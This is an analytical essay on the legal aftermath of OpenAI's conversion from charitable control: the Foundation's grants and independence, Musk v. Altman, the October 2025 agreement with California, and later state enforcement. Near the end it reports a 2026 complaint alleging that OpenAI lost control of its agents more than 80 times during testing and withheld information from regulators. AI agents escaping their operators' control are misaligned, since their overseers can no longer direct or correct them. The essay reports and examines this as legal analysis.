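The lawyers' other argument, that the health-care cases rested on special statutes, is wrong at least for Blue Cross. They cited section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, which covers a nonprofit that "operates or controls a health facility", such as a hospital, but Blue Cross was an insurer. The legislature also didn't pass the section until 1996, after the Blue Cross deal had closed.

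The principle that charitable assets must stay charitable, at their full value, comes from general charity law, so it applies to OpenAI as well as to Blue Cross. California did have a hold over Blue Cross that it lacks over OpenAI, because health insurers need a state regulator's approval to operate. OpenAI could have made a better argument by pointing to that difference.

The Blue Cross model would have had a serious drawback for OpenAI's charity. A health foundation can improve people's health without controlling an insurer, but an independent foundation with $130 billion and no say over OpenAI would have been close to the plan that the April 2025 open letter opposed. Still, the charity could have had both independence and control. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board and controls its companies.

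### The Foundation's independence and its giving

Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Foundation's grants so far give some evidence on both sides. PICO California, a community organizing network in the coalition, received $450,000 with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and it plans to keep pressing the Foundation. A company's public relations fund would not usually give a critic money on those terms.

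The Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it with company money. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid for its own membership, the charity saved the company an expense. A board with more directors from outside the company would be better able to refuse requests to cover such expenses.

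The Foundation is also free to spend slowly. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year. It is also exempt from the limits on how much of a business a private foundation may own. Those limits forced the sale of Alleghany shares in *Oberly*, and without the exemption the Foundation could not keep its 26% stake in OpenAI for long.

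The Foundation's giving has grown quickly. OpenAI reported about $7.6 million in grants on the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, and the 2025 total was about $41 million. Nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 community nonprofits in one round, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The Foundation then set a target of $1 billion for 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

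A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience but has given no timetable. It has decent reasons to start slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and waiting would leave it with more to give if the shares keep rising. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, money spent on AI resilience now should do far more good than money spent in ten years.

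Eyes on OpenAI calls for the Foundation to diversify its holdings in case AI valuations collapse. If it sold ordinary shares, the Foundation would keep its Class N power to appoint directors, but it would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing a director. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing. Once the company is listed, the Foundation will be able to sell shares much more easily, which will make it much harder to explain why it spends so little.

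## Who can enforce the rules, and what later cases can take from this one

The right to sue a charity for misusing its assets belongs mainly to the attorney general, who represents the public. Courts let very few others sue, partly so that charities don't spend their money fighting everyone with a grievance. OpenAI's critics therefore had to lobby the attorneys general of California and Delaware, or support Elon Musk, who had sued as a donor.

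### Who may sue

California lets the directors, officers and members of its own charities sue over a breach of charitable trust. That right would be little help at OpenAI, because the directors are the only members and they approved the restructuring unanimously.

Donors are in a weaker position. They can sometimes enforce conditions they attached to a gift, but a donor who gave money outright usually cannot sue over how it is used. A private person may instead ask California's attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name, though the attorney general is free to refuse.

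The restructuring also lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance the public benefit against profit. Under Delaware PBC law, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the company, or possibly less if it is listed. The Foundation easily qualifies, but it would be suing most of its own directors, because they also sit on the company's board. The other large shareholders mostly want profit. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article about the company's May 2025 letter, no court has held a Delaware PBC liable for failing its public mission.

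### Critics who could not sue

Meta, an OpenAI competitor, urged California's attorney general on 12 December 2024 to stop the restructuring. It warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a charity's tax status until they began making money (The Markup, 2025). Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, later made a similar point, calling the outcome of Musk's case a "brand new formula for Silicon Valley" (Inshorts, *Musk lawyer says ruling sets a ‘new formula for Silicon Valley'*).

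This argument exaggerates the tax advantage. OpenAI raised less than $140 million in donations, and investors put the billions that followed into a for-profit company. A startup that copied OpenAI would save little tax and have to leave a large part of its value with a charity. Founders who mainly want to get rich would do better with an ordinary company. Charitable status probably helped OpenAI more with recruiting and public trust than with tax, and later founders might well want those benefits.

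Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring. It argued that if AGI is close, the public has a strong interest in a charity controlling it, because a charity must put safety and public benefit ahead of investors' returns. Encode had no money at stake, but it had clashed with OpenAI over a California AI safety bill.

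Twelve former OpenAI employees filed their own brief in April 2025 through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Few outsiders could have given evidence about what OpenAI promised its staff. But not all of them were neutral. Todor Markov, one of the former employees, who called Altman "a person of low integrity", had moved to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

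Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), worked mostly through publicity and the attorneys general. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of material on OpenAI's governance and its directors' conflicts of interest. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, helped lead the Not For Private Gain campaign. Groups like these gain attention from a public fight with OpenAI, but neither stood to receive any of the charity's assets.

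OpenAI suspected that Musk was backing some of its critics. During his lawsuit it subpoenaed several of them, including Encode, The Midas Project and LASST. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, but answering one is expensive for a small group, and the prospect of that expense may discourage others from speaking up about a charity they have no right to sue.

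### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. He mainly claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, breached it by turning the charity into a commercial business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026).

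Musk also wanted to sue on behalf of Californians, so he and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for relator status. Meta supported the idea in its letter. California refused in April 2025, writing that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", as quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The concern was reasonable, since Musk had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets two months earlier.

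OpenAI promptly gave the federal court a copy of the refusal. Musk's lawyers said the decision left the public without proper representation and they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk did not ask for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity until April 2026. He would have answered part of California's objection if he had asked a year earlier.

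The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial. She considered the evidence for a charitable trust a toss-up and offered Musk an early trial. In May she dismissed some of his other claims, including false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. OpenAI twice asked her to end the case, arguing that Musk had sued too late. She refused both times and left that question to the jury.

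California allows three years for a charitable-trust claim like Musk's. OpenAI argued that this period had begun much earlier, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony about OpenAI's founding, Altman's dismissal and Brockman's private journal, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

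The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk had wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust.

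Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Press reports describe the appeal only as planned, and no ruling on it had been publicly reported by early December 2026. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

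The court never considered whether OpenAI had looted a charity, so the verdict does not set the precedent Musk described. But the case gives later donors a reason to sue early. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages over six years, and a donor who waits to see whether the first stage does any harm may lose the right to challenge it. California's attorney general has longer, generally ten years, to sue over charitable assets. The verdict leaves open a challenge to the October 2025 deal, which closed more than a year after Musk filed his federal case.

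### The force of the October 2025 agreements

California's memorandum of understanding is in effect a contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

The California Department of Justice also secured rights that make the promises easier to enforce. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review any of these changes at the Foundation's expense. Senior members of the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission.

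The agreement also has weaknesses. It sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Its formal parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group, the company, will do. OpenAI Group might therefore argue that California must enforce those promises through the Foundation. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's for-profit business signed for the Foundation, which raises doubts about the Foundation's independence from the business it is supposed to supervise.

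California relied on information from OpenAI, which could help the state because Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If OpenAI withheld something important about the price, for example, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer binds him. But he would first have to discover the omission, and his office depends largely on OpenAI for information.

Outsiders can see even less. When Not For Private Gain assessed the first 18 commitments in September 2026, it rated only five as compliant. It presumed compliance with another six, mostly because it had no evidence of a breach. For instance, the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right is private, so only OpenAI and the attorneys general can check it.

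OpenAI's restructuring sets no binding precedent. No court approved the deal, and Delaware's statement of no objection records only that state's decision not to challenge it. Under paragraph 23 of the California agreement, its terms do not determine either party's rights in "any other transaction or litigation". Another charity's lawyers can show the agreement to an attorney general, but they have no right to the same terms, and Bonta and his successors can ask for more.

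The dismissal of Musk's claims doesn't bind other courts either, because it comes from a trial court. Even a Ninth Circuit decision on California's charity law would not bind California's state courts. Later plaintiffs may find it most useful that a donor got a charitable-trust claim to trial after the attorney general had refused to help him. Another judge could find that persuasive, but would not have to follow it.

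### Enforcement in 2026

A year after the deal, both states were investigating OpenAI. California opened its investigation in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena, as Duball (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A subpoena only gathers evidence, so Delaware could use the results in a charity case, in another kind of case, or not at all.

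California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without proper oversight. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

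The caption lists California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions charity law or the October 2025 agreement, though the accusations overlap with OpenAI's promises. Bonta says OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and the agreement requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety matters. He says OpenAI withheld information, and the company had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations. He also filed in the court that the agreement names for disputes.

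He probably had practical reasons for choosing other laws. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what the directors considered in making their decisions. A nuisance case can focus on the danger to the public, and the unfair competition law carries civil penalties that the agreement lacks. That law also covers business practices that break other laws, so he may be able to add a charity claim later.

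Still, the choice matters for charity law. If California wins, the case will show that a state can punish an AI company for unsafe testing, which a state could also do to a company that had never been a charity. The case may not test whether the Foundation did its job. It could also cost the charity money, since the state is seeking penalties from the Foundation as well as the company.

### What other boards might copy

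Critics fear that future boards will learn to trade charitable control for shares through private negotiation. The fear has some basis, since OpenAI never had to justify the trade to a judge and the attorneys general never published a full account of why they found the terms acceptable. A board with a valuable asset can now cite a very large deal that was settled by private negotiation.

The deal is a poor model for other charities, although supporters including Senator Chris Coons of Delaware have called it one. The secrecy around its price and safety terms prevents other boards from copying its safeguards. They can still copy its basic arrangement, which is useful because it lets a nonprofit raise money from ordinary investors and keep the right to appoint the board.

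A third view is that the deal showed charity law can be enforced effectively. Two state officials made one of the world's most valuable startups drop its plan to end nonprofit control without a trial. I think this view is right about control, where the change is public and large, but there is much less evidence that the officials improved the price.

Their success also depended on unusual circumstances. OpenAI had to restructure quickly or risk losing billions in funding, so even the threat of a lawsuit was powerful. Journalists, competitors, former employees and Nobel laureates were watching. A smaller charity with a patient buyer would face little of this pressure, and its state's attorney general might not have the money for an investment bank and a long investigation. A deal with weaker protections than OpenAI's could therefore pass review more easily.

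So far no charity or AI company appears to have copied the deal. Few could, because the other leading AI developers did not start as charities. Research institutes and other nonprofits that own a fast-growing technology business are more likely to copy it, but they may take years to reach the same point.

Legislators have done little to prepare for later cases. In early 2025 a California bill, AB 501, would have stopped AI nonprofits like OpenAI from becoming for-profit companies. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Diane Papan, then replaced the text with an unrelated measure on aircraft liens. A law for technology charities, similar to California's rules for nonprofit health facilities, could require public notice, a published valuation and a hearing, so that the next attorney general would not have to bargain for them.
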